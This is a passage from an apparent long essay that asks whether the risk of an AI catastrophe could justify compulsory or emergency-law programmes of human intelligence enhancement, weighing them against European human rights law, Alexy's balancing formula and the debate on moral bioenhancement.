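The halt and the programme together are worth 1.57 points, while their separate effects add up to 1.22, so Benson-Tilsen is right that they are complements. But most of the benefit comes from the halt. Even a halt with a one-in-five chance of lasting the full 20 years, and no effect otherwise, would be worth slightly more than the programme. On the same assumptions, a one-year delay from a cap on computing has about a 1-in-3,300 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and Anthropic's delay, assumed to be three days, has about a 1-in-400,000 chance.

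The table leaves out one benefit of a halt. Even if nobody ever solved alignment, delaying the catastrophe by 20 years would give billions of people up to 20 more years of life.

If the treaty and enhancement are complements, a court could not tell a government to sign the treaty instead, because the treaty alone would leave more danger than the two together. The government would still have to show that no gentler use of the time gained by a halt would work as well, and a long halt makes that harder. Twenty years might be enough for ordinary researchers to make progress on alignment or for scientists to learn how to enhance adults, who can consent, and it would give voluntary reprogenetics time to spread. People who want to compel others in an emergency usually say there is no time to persuade them, but a long halt would provide that time.

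Even without a treaty, compulsion is hard to justify as necessary. A programme that needs 10,000 children over ten years would need fewer than one in 100,000 births worldwide. Doctors have already helped millions of couples conceive through IVF, and many parents would like a clever child. A mandate could achieve more than a voluntary programme only if too few people volunteered, and the government could then offer to pay for the treatment before forcing anyone.

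### Enhancement as a public health measure

Paying people is itself a policy that needs justifying, and payments can range from covering the clinic's bill to a large reward. In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Ethics of Human Genomic Enhancement*, the philosopher Tess Johnson (2022) developed a way to compare such policies. She argues that the debate has focused too much on individuals, and proposes assessing heritable enhancements as public health measures.

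Johnson first asks whose interests the enhancement affects, whether it benefits the population as a whole, and whether any harm to individuals or groups is acceptable. She then asks whether the benefits and harms are fairly distributed, and finally compares different policies for introducing the same enhancement. She applies this framework to genetic immunization against disease and to improved memory, and concludes that some enhancements would be desirable public health measures.

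The AI argument fits this approach poorly. A child whose genes protect her from an infection may also protect the people around her by not passing it on, whatever she does with her life, but a very intelligent child protects nobody from AI unless she chooses to work on the problem and succeeds. Johnson also discusses a duty of collective easy rescue, the idea that people should accept small burdens when together they can prevent a great harm. Unlike most vaccinations, a round of IVF is not a small burden.

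Johnson's last step resembles the necessity test but is narrower, since it would compare a subsidy for enhancement with a mandate, not enhancement with a treaty. Anyone applying her framework to AI would have to add measures unrelated to genes. Public health officials already think this broadly when they consider cleaning up a city's water as well as vaccinating people against cholera.

### Alexy's weight formula

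A measure that passes the necessity step still has to be worth its cost. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy turned this last judgement into a formula. In simplified form, which assumes that the two principles in conflict matter equally in the abstract, it is

weight = (importance of the aim × reliability) / (seriousness of the interference × reliability)

Importance and seriousness can each be light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). Each side's reliability is 1 if its factual premises are certain, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false. The measure passes if the result is above 1, and the right prevails if it is below 1. A grave interference therefore needs firmer evidence than a slight one, as in the rule American courts follow for committing someone to a mental hospital.

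Preventing extinction has an importance of 4. The premise that enhancement would prevent it is not evidently false, which is about the best one can say for it, so its reliability is 1/4. Compulsory IVF is a serious interference, and there is no doubt that it would occur:

(4 × 1/4) / (4 × 1) = 0.25

The mandate fails. A voluntary programme might interfere only lightly with anyone's rights, for instance by putting some social pressure on couples:

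(4 × 1/4) / (1 × 1) = 1

This is a tie, and Alexy leaves ties to the legislature. Parliament could run the programme or decline to.

The treaty's score depends largely on how seriously one thinks it interferes with researchers. If it is plausible that a halt would prevent extinction, and losing one's field of research is a moderate interference, the treaty also ties. If that loss is a serious interference, the treaty scores 0.5 and fails. Inspecting AI companies is a light interference, so on the same evidence it would score 2 and pass.

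### Does the scale cap extinction by fiat?

Someone who fears extinction will object that the scale determines the result in advance, because it rates one person's death as serious and cannot rate the deaths of eight billion people any higher. If extinction could score more than 16, the mandate would pass on the same evidence.

Alexy also has a finer scale, which divides each of the three grades into three and runs from 1 to 256. If extinction scores 256 and compulsory IVF scores 64, the lowest of the serious grades, the mandate ties. If compulsory IVF is one grade worse, at 128, the mandate scores 0.5 and fails. The verdict on this scale depends on how serious a judge thinks compulsory IVF is, and extinction still cannot score above 256.

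A defender of the cap can say that it applies to both sides, since forcing a million women counts no more than forcing one. The cap also makes sense if the scale measures what happens to each individual, because nobody can lose more than their life. Measuring harm this way is sensible in a dispute between a newspaper and a politician, but it is a poor measure of extinction, which would also end everything that people have built together and hoped to pass on.

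Uncapping the scale causes a different problem. Reliability in the formula describes the quality of the evidence, and the formula has no separate term for the probability of success. Suppose officials add that term and multiply the aim's importance by the programme's 1-in-500 chance. With extinction capped at 4, even the voluntary programme scores only 0.002, and a small tax to fund the search for dangerous asteroids would fail too, because an impact is so unlikely. Officials would have to lift the cap to allow ordinary precautions. But if they let importance grow with the number of lives, nearly any measure with some link to AI would pass, as it does when threshold deontologists multiply the lives at stake by the probability of saving them.

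The mandate would still fail if the cap were lifted, because courts start balancing only after a measure has been shown to be necessary. Giving extinction a higher score does not make the mandate more necessary, because it does not make volunteers harder to find.

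## The European ban on heritable genome editing: could an emergency suspend it?

In much of Europe, doctors may not edit an embryo and start a pregnancy with it even if everyone involved agrees, so a programme that relied on editing could not go ahead with volunteers alone. A treaty forbids this in the countries that have joined it, and many countries also have their own bans.

The treaty is the Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), usually called the Oviedo Convention after the Spanish city where it was first signed. The Council of Europe is an organization of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Editing an embryo for intelligence fails both conditions that Article 13 sets for changing a human genome: the purpose must be to prevent, diagnose or treat, and the aim must not be "to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants".

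The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on the treaty describes an "ultimate fear" that somebody will change the human genome to produce individuals or whole groups with chosen characteristics, and it warns that misuse of genetics could endanger the species. The ban in Article 13 and the AI argument therefore both start from a feared disaster for humanity, though nobody estimated the probability of the disaster that motivated the ban.

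A cancer patient may still have chemotherapy that alters sperm cells, because nobody intends that effect. Scientists may edit embryos, eggs and sperm in the laboratory if an ethics body or regulator approves. Article 13 does not cover embryo selection, because choosing an embryo changes nobody's genome. Article 12 restricts tests for genetic diseases to health purposes, but IQ is not a disease, so the convention probably does not stop a couple from buying IQ predictions for their embryos. It does forbid using IVF to choose a child's sex, except to avoid a serious sex-linked disease.

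A Council of Europe committee reviewed Article 13 between 2020 and 2022 and left it unchanged. In *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022), the committee explained that "preventive" means preventing a disease or disorder as doctors define it, for example in the World Health Organization's classification. Under that definition, a government could not classify raising children's intelligence as "preventive" because it might help avert an AI catastrophe.

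### Which countries it binds

The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) lists 31 countries that had ratified the convention by November 2025, among them France, Spain, Switzerland and Türkiye. Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden had signed it but not ratified it, and Germany, Ireland and the United Kingdom had done neither. The United States, Canada, Australia and Japan helped prepare the text and are eligible to join, but none had signed, so the convention does not restrain the American companies that want to edit embryos.

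National laws also ban germline editing in many countries outside the convention. According to the Council of Europe Parliamentary Assembly's *The use of new genetic technologies in human beings* (2017), every EU country and many others already prohibited it. The Assembly wanted countries that had not joined the convention at least to forbid pregnancies with edited embryos. It also warned that European bans would not prevent such births elsewhere, and the following year He Jiankui's work in China led to the birth of gene-edited babies.

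Even in a country that has joined, someone who thinks the government has broken Article 13 cannot sue under the convention at the European Court of Human Rights. Each member state must provide its own courts and penalties.

### No exception, even for war

Article 26 of the convention lets a state restrict many of the convention's rights by law where this is necessary in a democratic society for public safety, public health, the prevention of crime or the rights of others. A state may isolate a patient with a serious infectious disease, for instance. But Article 26 does not allow a state to restrict Article 13, which contains the ban, for these reasons. The Council of Europe's drafters also left national security out of the permitted reasons and ruled out war and armed conflict as grounds for an exception. It is therefore hard to see how a survey of AI researchers could justify lifting the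 ban.

The right to refuse medical treatment is not on the protected list. On a literal reading, a state could therefore force treatment on a woman for public safety, if that were necessary and proportionate, but could never let a willing couple edit an embryo. The drafters had to allow for treating a violent psychiatric patient who refuses, whereas nobody in 1997 had a pressing use for heritable editing. The lack of exceptions to Article 13 therefore does not show that they thought editing was the worse wrong, or that the article protects the most important right at stake.

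The list also omits Article 18's ban on creating embryos for research. That ban matters because Egli's team edited one-cell embryos, and most spare IVF embryos have already divided. A government worried about AI could try to argue that public safety requires such research, without challenging the ban on edited babies, but it would still have to show that the research was necessary.

### How governments suspend rights

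Other human rights treaties do provide for emergencies. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every member of the Council of Europe, lets a state derogate, or formally suspend some of its duties for a time. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) sets out the conditions. There must be a war or another public emergency "threatening the life of the nation". The state's measures must go no further than the situation strictly requires, and they must be consistent with its other duties under international law. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that most countries have ratified, sets much the same test and also requires the state to officially proclaim the emergency.

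Even in an emergency, both treaties forbid states to torture people, treat them inhumanly or enslave them, and the Covenant also forbids medical experiments without consent. The first attempts to edit embryos for intelligence would surely be experiments, so no emergency would allow a government to force women to take part. The Strasbourg court has already found that sterilization without consent can be inhuman or degrading treatment, and compulsory IVF might count as such too.

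Derogation is poorly suited to a government that only wants to let willing couples edit. It suspends duties under the European Convention on Human Rights, which does not mention genome editing, and the Oviedo Convention has no derogation clause. Since a derogating state must still respect its other treaties, a country that has joined both conventions could not use derogation to escape Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention. The doctrine is still worth applying, because judges have used it for more than sixty years to decide when a feared disaster justifies suspending rights.

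### Ireland, Greece and Britain

In 1957, when the Irish Republican Army was carrying out attacks on the border with Northern Ireland, Ireland detained suspected members without trial. One of them, Gerard Lawless, was held from July to December, and his detention led to the European Court of Human Rights' first case, according to the London Review of Books' *Short Cuts*. The judges defined an emergency as "an exceptional situation of crisis or emergency which affects the whole population" and threatens the organized life of the community. The authentic French text adds that the danger must be imminent, according to Law and Pluralism's *Lawless v. Ireland (No. 3)*. The judges ruled against Lawless because they accepted that the government had reasonably deduced an emergency from several facts, including the existence of a secret army on Irish territory, according to *Lawless v Ireland (No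 3)*.

The colonels who seized power in Greece in 1967 also suspended rights, saying that they had saved the country from a Communist takeover. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time examined cases before the Court did. The colonels' defence depended on a prediction of what the Communists would have done. The Commission looked at the evidence for itself and in 1969 found no emergency. It required a danger that was actual or imminent, and so exceptional that the ordinary restrictions for public safety were plainly inadequate.

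After September 11, 2001, Britain gave itself the power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely if it could not safely deport them. Several spent more than three years in custody. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom*, they argued that an "inchoate fear" of an attack was not enough for a derogation. The Court disagreed in 2009, holding that a state need not wait for disaster to strike. It noted the London bombings of July 2005, which happened years after Britain had derogated. According to the Inner Temple Library's *A and Others v United Kingdom (Application No 3455/05)* (2009), Britain still lost because the measures discriminated unjustifiably between foreigners and British citizens. The detainees had pointed out that British suspects were dangerous too, and that Britain could have used milder controls.

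The European Court of Human Rights generally trusts a government's view that an emergency exists, because officials are in "direct and continuous contact with the pressing needs of the moment". But in 2021 the Court rejected Armenia's claim that large protests in Yerevan after an election had threatened the life of the nation.

### An imminent danger and a remedy twenty years away

Suppose a European government cites the danger from AI and derogates to run a programme of editing for intelligence. The danger is certainly large enough. When British judges considered the detention of the terrorism suspects, Lord Hoffmann thought that terrorists could kill many people without threatening the life of the nation, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would clearly threaten it.

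Imminence is harder to show. Under the ruling against Britain, the government would not have to name a date. But British officials in 2001 feared an attack that could have come at any time, whereas the experts who answered the 2026 survey gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, and most of them thought a catastrophe unlikely even then. Judges also have less reason to trust officials here. Officials usually know more than judges about a secret army or a group of bombers, but both can read the same surveys about AI, and officials know no more about 2050 unless AI companies or spies have told the government something that outsiders do not know.

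The sooner AGI is likely to arrive, the easier it is for the government to show that the danger is imminent, but the harder it is to show that editing embryos would help. Even if clinics could edit embryos for intelligence today, the children would need about twenty years to grow up. The table assumes, as before, that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year.

| Yearly chance of AGI | Chance that AGI arrives within 5 years | Chance of no AGI for 20 years |
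|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 67% |
| 5% | 23% | 36% |
| 10% | 41% | 12% |
| 25% | 76% | 0.3% |

The government needs the yearly chance of AGI arriving to be around 25% to call the danger imminent, but the children would then almost certainly grow up too late. The chance would have to be around 2% for the government to show that they would probably be in time, and AGI would then probably be more than two decades away.

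Its lawyers could reply that an emergency depends on when people have to act, which may be long before the harm occurs. If the sea will flood a city in twenty years and a sea wall takes twenty years to build, work must start now. The International Court of Justice gave this argument some support in 1997, when it accepted, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. But an AI catastrophe with a probability of 5%, or even 25%, is neither certain nor inevitable.

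Work on editing embryos for intelligence could start now without suspending the ban. Nobody can yet make such edits, so scientists would first need years of laboratory research, which Article 13 allows. By the time a clinic was ready to start a pregnancy, parliament would have had ample time to debate the law and change it in the usual way. It is therefore hard to argue that the situation strictly requires emergency powers, which are meant for occasions when even a few months would be too long to wait.

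The government would also have to explain why it chose this measure. Britain locked up foreigners while leaving equally dangerous citizens free. A state that allowed edited children but let companies on its territory keep building more powerful AI would have a similar problem. Judges would first ask about less restrictive measures, such as inspecting those companies or stopping their largest training runs.

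### After the emergency ends

Derogation is supposed to be "temporary, limited and supervised", according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Derogation in time of emergency* (2022). But the Court has never explicitly required the emergency itself to be temporary, and it accepted that one in Northern Ireland continued for many years. It does consider whether the state has kept the need for its measures under review, and it applies a stricter test as the danger declines. The state must also tell the Council of Europe when it has resumed its normal duties.

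Restoring a ban on editing would not undo the edits already made. If 10,000 people carry an edit on both copies of a chromosome and each has two children with an unedited partner, all 20,000 children will inherit one copy of the edit. If those children and their descendants also have two children each with unedited partners, about 20,000 people in every later generation will carry the edit.

This does not rule out a derogation, because other emergency measures also have permanent effects. The British detainees could not get back the years they spent in custody. But Britain could release them, and the effects ended with the people it had detained. Inherited edits would affect people born long after the emergency ended, so a judge could hardly treat the measure as minor merely because the government promised it would be short.

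### Easier ways out

A government determined to allow editing could leave the Oviedo Convention without an emergency. Article 37 lets any country withdraw by giving notice, and the country does not have to give a reason. Withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed, so a country that gave notice on 10 January would no longer be bound from 1 May.

Amending the convention is slower. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in committee and then the approval of the Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments. It takes effect once five countries have accepted it, including at least four Council of Europe members, and binds only the countries that accept it. A few states could thus permit editing while the others kept the ban, but they would first have to persuade most of the committee.

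A country that has not yet joined the convention has another option, because on joining it can make a reservation that exempts it from a provision conflicting with its existing law. Armenia did this when it ratified the convention in October 2025, because its law lets a family with three children of the same sex choose the sex of the next one. The ban on sex selection is on the same protected list as the ban on heritable genome editing. A country whose law already allowed heritable editing could presumably make a similar reservation to Article 13 when it joined.

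Where the ban is purely national, ordinary legislation can lift or relax it. In 2015, for example, Britain legalized mitochondrial donation, which replaces an egg's or embryo's faulty mitochondria with healthy ones from another woman. Daughters can pass the change on. Parliament acted to spare children an inherited disease and did not need to declare an emergency. In the United States, the ban has depended since 2015 on a clause in annual spending laws, so it would lapse if Congress stopped renewing it.

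Changing the law openly also leads to a better debate, because a government that leaves the treaty or repeals a statute has to persuade people that children should have edited genomes, which is the question voters and prospective parents care about. A government that derogates has to argue instead that there is no time for the normal procedure.

### Do parents have a right to edit?

Some lawyers think the ban itself needs justifying. Ossareh's *Would You Like Blue Eyes with That?* (2017) argues that the US Constitution's protection of decisions about procreation and upbringing extends to modifying embryos. On this view, parents have a right to restore an embryo's health, and perhaps to enhance it, and the Supreme Court would probably have to strike down state laws that interfered with that right.

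The argument has since become harder to make. It draws on the same line of privacy cases as *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022. In overturning it, the Court asked whether the right was deeply rooted in the nation's history, a difficult test for a technology that hardly exists. Ossareh had anticipated part of the problem and suggested that older reproductive technologies could supply the history, but the first child conceived through IVF was born only in 1978.

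The European Court of Human Rights has recognized a narrower right. In *Costa and Pavan v. Italy* (2012), a couple who both carried the gene for cystic fibrosis wanted to use IVF and screen their embryos for the disease. Italian law prohibited this, although it would have allowed the woman to abort a fetus with the disease. The court found the law incoherent and ruled that Italy had violated the couple's right to respect for their private and family life.

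In *Parrillo v. Italy* (2015), a woman whose partner had died wanted to donate their five frozen embryos, left from IVF, to scientific research, but Italy prohibited such donations. The judges agreed that the decision concerned her private life, but they upheld the ban because European countries disagreed about embryo research and Italy therefore had wide discretion.

Neither case would much help a couple who wanted to edit an embryo for intelligence. Costa and Pavan wanted to avoid a serious disease, and Italy had undermined its own ban by allowing abortion for the same reason. Editing for intelligence treats no disease, and no EU country allows heritable editing. A couple who challenged a ban on choosing embryos by predicted IQ might have a slightly stronger case, since selection doesn't alter the genome. But *Parrillo* suggests that the judges would leave the matter to national parliaments.

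### Does the genome have dignity?

Many official statements defend bans like Article 13 by appealing to human dignity. UNESCO's declaration on the human genome, also from 1997, connects the genome with the unity and inherent dignity of humanity. In 2015 UNESCO's bioethics committee concluded that enhancement and non-medical selection "jeopardize the inherent and therefore equal dignity of all human beings".

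Gurcan (2024), in *Moral equality and reprogenetic autonomy in the genomic era*, doubts this. The view that dignity requires accepting our natural limits reflects a particular ideal of human life, which others can reasonably reject, so it is a poor basis for a law that binds everyone. Gurcan also uses Bostrom's argument that the earliest humans might not have regarded people today as human, yet the changes since then have not taken away anyone's dignity. There is also no duty to preserve the present distribution of genes, which already makes people unequal by chance.

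Gurcan would still forbid choices that cause the child pain, shorten her life or express contempt for some group, as well as choices made by parents unwilling to love her. The last restriction could apply to parents who wanted a child only for her possible contribution to AI safety.

The essay deals only with selection and non-heritable changes, but its main point also applies to heritable editing. If dignity does not depend on having particular genes, someone with an edited genome has as much dignity as anyone else, and so do her children. This criticism does not undermine the German court's rule against treating a person as a mere object, because that rule concerns how the state treats people, whatever their genes.

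The bioethics committee also fears that many separate choices by parents could add up to something resembling eugenics, and it shares the concern that screening demeans people with disabilities. These worries do not depend on the genome having dignity. Gurcan would rather address such effects through social reforms than by restricting parents. That may be too optimistic, since societies have been slow to end discrimination against disabled people even without the new technology.

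A defender of Article 13 can also argue, without appealing to dignity, that editing mistakes could harm later generations. This seems the best reason for the ban at present. It would be much weaker if editing became reliably safe, and parliaments could then consider relaxing the ban to prevent disease, whether or not they feared an AI catastrophe.

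## Compulsory moral enhancement: does the argument license coercion?

Article 13 restrains people who want to change a child's genes, but in 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued for compelling people who might not want to change. They feared that technology was giving a few people the power to kill everyone. They proposed moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes or other biological methods to make people more altruistic and fair. No such treatment existed, but they thought a safe one should be "obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water", as quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*. Savulescu opposes forcing parents to select the best child, but he accepted compulsion here because the people who most needed the treatment would be least likely to ask for it.

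Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes the argument, which has five steps:

1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do equally great good.
2. Science increasingly lets small groups, or even individuals, kill millions, and making people cleverer would speed this up.
3. Among billions of people, a few will want to do this unless humanity becomes much more moral.
4. Nobody can yet improve people's morals that much.
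5. Until somebody can, scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and faster progress is worse still.

Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, include AI among the dangers and expect that millions of people may gain the power to destroy life on Earth this century. Suppose that a million people have this power and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in any year. The chance that somebody uses it is then about 63% a year. If a perfect treatment were voluntary and half of the would-be destroyers refused it, the risk would still be 39%. Compulsion would eliminate the remaining risk, but only if the treatment were perfect. A compulsory treatment that cut each person's chance of using the power by 90% would leave a risk of 9.5% a year, or 63% over ten years.

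Benson-Tilsen also starts from the idea that harming is easier than helping. He concludes that humanity needs more intelligence, while Persson and Savulescu concluded in 2008 that more intelligence without better morals would add to the danger. A government that took both fears seriously would have conflicting reasons to require and to prevent the creation of more intelligent children.

### Survival and the freedom to do wrong

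Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, points out that moral bioenhancement would itself require a great deal of science, so slowing science would delay the remedy. Persson and Savulescu had compared further progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain. Fenton answers that the gain is small only for people who already live well. People who suffer from disease or failed harvests could gain far more, and without cleverer scientists humanity might not stop climate change. This is a good defence of cognitive enhancement, but it mostly doesn't address compulsion. She comes closest when she remarks that "moral impermissibility is moral impermissibility, regardless of the possible benefits".

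Harris objects to compulsion more directly. He thinks doing good has merit only if the person could have done wrong. He says he would not wish to give up freedom for survival, though he might lack the courage when the time came. He also doubts the treatment would work. A well-meaning fool could cause a disaster as easily as a villain, and a drug that reduced hatred might also reduce the anger people rightly feel towards murderers.

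He denies that harming is easier than helping, citing a passenger who stopped a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people in 2009. Persson and Savulescu reply that most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day, but people can save a planeload of passengers only when something has already endangered them. Their argument is stronger. They also accept that fools are dangerous, and claim only that moral enhancement is necessary for safety, not sufficient.

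Persson and Savulescu argue that moral enhancement would not make people unfree, because enhanced people would act for the same reasons as the most moral people do today, and nobody thinks virtuous people are unfree. This is convincing for people who chose the treatment, but someone who was forced to take it could act freely afterwards and still have a complaint against the state for forcing them. Robert Sparrow's *Better living through chemistry* argues that the main threat to freedom is the power enhancers would hold over the enhanced, even if the drug made people more autonomous.

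The philosopher Parker Crutchfield goes further than Persson and Savulescu and argues that a compulsory programme should be covert, according to *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters*. Secrecy would spare people the experience of coercion, but it would make the problem Sparrow describes much worse. People who did not know about the drug could not report side effects, challenge it in court or vote against it. *Why Public Health Is Not About Public Goods* imagines officials adding a compound like the hormone oxytocin to drinking water to reduce hostility between groups. It argues that there are compelling reasons not to count this as genuine public health, even if everybody benefited.

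Gibson's *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (2020) reports that Persson and Savulescu defended compulsion again in 2013 but later moved away from it. In *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* (2017), they argue instead that people who ought to do something have a moral duty to use whatever safe and affordable means would make it easier. They have not ruled out force altogether. In *Reply to Commentaries*, Savulescu, Douglas and Persson hold that an enhancement that undermines someone's autonomy could still be justified in certain circumstances.

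Gibson suggests that compulsion may be unnecessary because partial uptake could protect everyone, as vaccination does through herd immunity. The comparison is imperfect because a virus dies out when it runs out of people to infect, while a bomber can attack even if all his neighbours are moral. Partial uptake could still help somewhat, since more conscientious neighbours might notice him and call the police.

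### Putting other measures into the argument

Without the details about drugs and weapons, the argument for compulsion has this form:

1. A certain measure would lower the risk of human extinction by a worthwhile amount.
2. If a measure would do that, people's rights against it yield.
3. So people's rights against this measure yield.

The measure could equally be compulsory embryo selection. If AGI without solved alignment kills everyone, each enhanced child in the illustrative programme of 10,000 saves about 1,600 lives in expectation. A couple's refusal to take part would then lead to more expected deaths than almost any murderer causes, and the state could punish them accordingly.

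A government could also limit who may have children. Benson-Tilsen worries that parents willing to break rules might raise children who break rules, including rules about AI. A government that believed this could forbid such people to reproduce, as governments have done to prevent much smaller dangers.

In an aside to their third step, Persson and Savulescu mention that a drastic cut in population or mass genetic screening and selection might also reduce the danger, but they see "no morally acceptable way of achieving these sufficiently effectively". If survival can override the right to refuse a drug, they need to explain why it cannot override the right to have children. They could say that taking a drug is a much smaller burden, but then the strength of the right matters as well as the risk of extinction, and the second premise is false as it stands.

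This kind of objection is a *reductio ad absurdum*. It shows that someone's premises lead to a conclusion they cannot accept, so at least one premise must be wrong, but it does not show which one. Anyone who accepts the AI argument but rejects compulsory embryo selection has to choose a premise to give up, and each choice has drawbacks.

### What it costs to stop there

Most supporters of reproductive enhancement would say that they want only to permit it, so nobody would be coerced. That describes their policy fairly, but it does not answer the reductio, because the second premise applies to any measure that lowers the risk and would support a mandate if too few people volunteered. Supporters can avoid this by giving up the second premise, but they could then no longer claim that a possible catastrophe overrides anybody's rights. Losing that claim barely weakens the case for embryo selection,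 because the couple choosing among ten embryos wronged nobody. It weakens the case for editing more. If the first edited children face a serious risk of injury, supporters can no longer say that preventing extinction makes the risk acceptable.

A threshold deontologist can reply that graver infringements need larger benefits, so a rule that permits a tax may not permit forced pregnancy. Suppose that 8,000 women volunteer for the programme and the state forces another 2,000 to take part. If forcing them raises the chance of preventing a catastrophe by 1 in 2,500, it saves 3.2 million expected lives, or 1,600 for each woman forced. A threshold of 1,000 expected lives, the figure used earlier for killing, would allow the coercion. To protect the women, the threshold must also require a reasonable chance of success. That requirement seems right, but it removes the AI argument's main strength,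 the claim that enormous stakes make up for a small chance. The argument could still support light burdens, such as taxes to fund research.

Coercion might fail or backfire. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* warns that existing methods alter particular capacities rather than morality as a whole. More empathy, for example, might make people kinder to their own group and harsher in retaliating against outsiders. Compulsory embryo selection could also turn the public against voluntary clinics, and children whose mothers were forced to have them might not want to work on the problem the state wanted them to solve.

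This reply rejects the first premise and keeps the second. It makes a woman's rights depend on the incompetence of officials, so she would lose them once somebody designed a mandate that worked. It also creates a problem for the AI argument, because people can ask for the same proof that voluntary enhancement works, and nobody has shown that cleverer children would reduce the danger from AI.

The most secure protection against coercion is to hold that **some rights are absolute**. If the state may never force medical treatment on a competent adult, it may not do so however great the estimated danger. An absolutist would have to refuse to force a single injection on someone even if it were certain to save all eight billion people, including the person injected. Harris hopes that he would choose freedom over survival, but he is speaking of his own life, and it is harder to make that choice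 for everyone else. How much absolutism weakens the AI argument depends on which rights are absolute. Voluntary enhancement can continue if the only absolute right is control of one's own body, but almost all of it is ruled out if embryos have an absolute right to life.

A threshold that accounts for the chance of success seems the best of these replies. It would allow one forced injection to save humanity without allowing every speculative plan to override people's rights.

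### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Some people accept coercion in extreme cases. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not black balls, because they need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made an atomic bomb at home from common materials. Even if very few people wanted to destroy a city, some would have done it, and civilization might have collapsed.

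Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from secretly doing what almost everyone condemns, they struggle to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom considers restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing everyone very effectively and strengthening global government. To illustrate such policing, he describes a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be very confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

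If people really could make atomic bombs at home, many opponents of compulsory IVF would accept such surveillance. Accepting it would not commit them to the second premise, which covers any worthwhile reduction in risk, because in Bostrom's case disaster is almost certain without surveillance, surveillance would probably work, and nothing milder would.

AI does not yet fit this description. The most powerful systems need large data centres, so governments can inspect a few companies without watching everyone. If better algorithms eventually let people build a superintelligence on a home computer, AI would fit the description much more closely. Surveillance could then begin to help immediately, while enhanced children would first have to grow up.

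In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) discuss a still more intrusive example, which they call the God Machine. This computer reads everyone's thoughts and changes the mind of anyone who is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape. The person never notices, and remains free to commit lesser wrongs such as petty theft. An elected assembly could review borderline cases, but the machine would also stop the assembly's members from legalizing the torture of innocent people. Persson and Savulescu doubt that anyone will ever build it. They regard its interference as bad in itself, but justified by the greater harm it prevents.

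Harris calls the machine horrific, and in *Moral Blindness* (2016) he questions whether something that denies people the chance to choose to be good can count as moral enhancement. Even if Persson and Savulescu are right about the machine, their defence does not extend to compulsory reproduction. The machine interferes only with people who are about to commit an atrocity, which nobody has a right to do, whereas a woman who refuses IVF is not about to harm anyone.

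### Genomic liberty

Benson-Tilsen wants technology for raising intelligence but rejects compulsory use of it. *The principle of genomic liberty* states that parents have the right to choose their children's genomes and that this right protects them from the state. He compares it to freedom of speech, which also has exceptions. The state could forbid changes that are clearly very unsafe, that would remove a core part of human nature such as empathy, or that would cause extreme harm to other people. It could also forbid using someone's DNA without consent and making a child permanently unable to communicate how she feels. It could restrict the choices of parents who are severely incapable of judging.

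Parents' right not to intervene is among the most strongly protected. Benson-Tilsen considers one exception, for a child who might suffer all her life without being able to tell anyone. He finds the prospect unthinkable, yet leans towards letting even her parents refuse. He also believes that parents have a moral reason to choose a child who will benefit others. He would let them select genes in the hope that their child will make scientific discoveries, but he does not want the law to require such choices.

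The exception for extreme harm could work against his own plan, because a government that expected enhanced people to speed up AGI could cite the exception to ban enhancement. His examples suggest that the government would need strong evidence. It might ban a combination of genes very likely to produce an extreme psychopath, but not one that might produce a difficult person with creative gifts, because the harm would not be clear, probable and large enough.

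In *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, he explains why he distrusts collective goals for reproduction. Eugenicists in the early 20th century disagreed about politics, science and race, and some of their policies involved no force. He thinks they shared the belief that some traits are good and others bad, that these traits affect everybody, and that society should therefore make sure children have the good ones. Once people think this way, they multiply the benefit by the size of the population, and one person's liberty looks small beside the total. People who make the AI argument do the same multiplication with a larger number.

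His alternative, genomic emancipation, is to develop the technology so that parents can make these choices for their own children. The state could give every parent a voucher for a clinic, but not one that pays only for certain traits. It therefore could not subsidize higher predicted IQ specifically, although that would be one of the most direct ways to serve his plan. He accepts this limit, which is some evidence that he means what he says.

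Still, *FAQ* names reducing the danger from AGI as a "strong background motivation" for Benson-Tilsen, and his wording leaves some room for exceptions. He says that reproductive goals should not become collective "unless absolutely necessary", and that a benefit to society, "almost regardless" of its size, does not justify imposing genes on anyone. A commenter objected that his rules left no effective way to stop parents from competing to have ever taller sons, and worried that countries might take reckless risks in a race to raise intelligence. Benson-Tilsen replied that he was "not an absolutist" about genomic liberty. He would let the state intervene in some cases, almost always to prevent a genetic change rather than require one, but would rather rely on strong professional norms among clinics.

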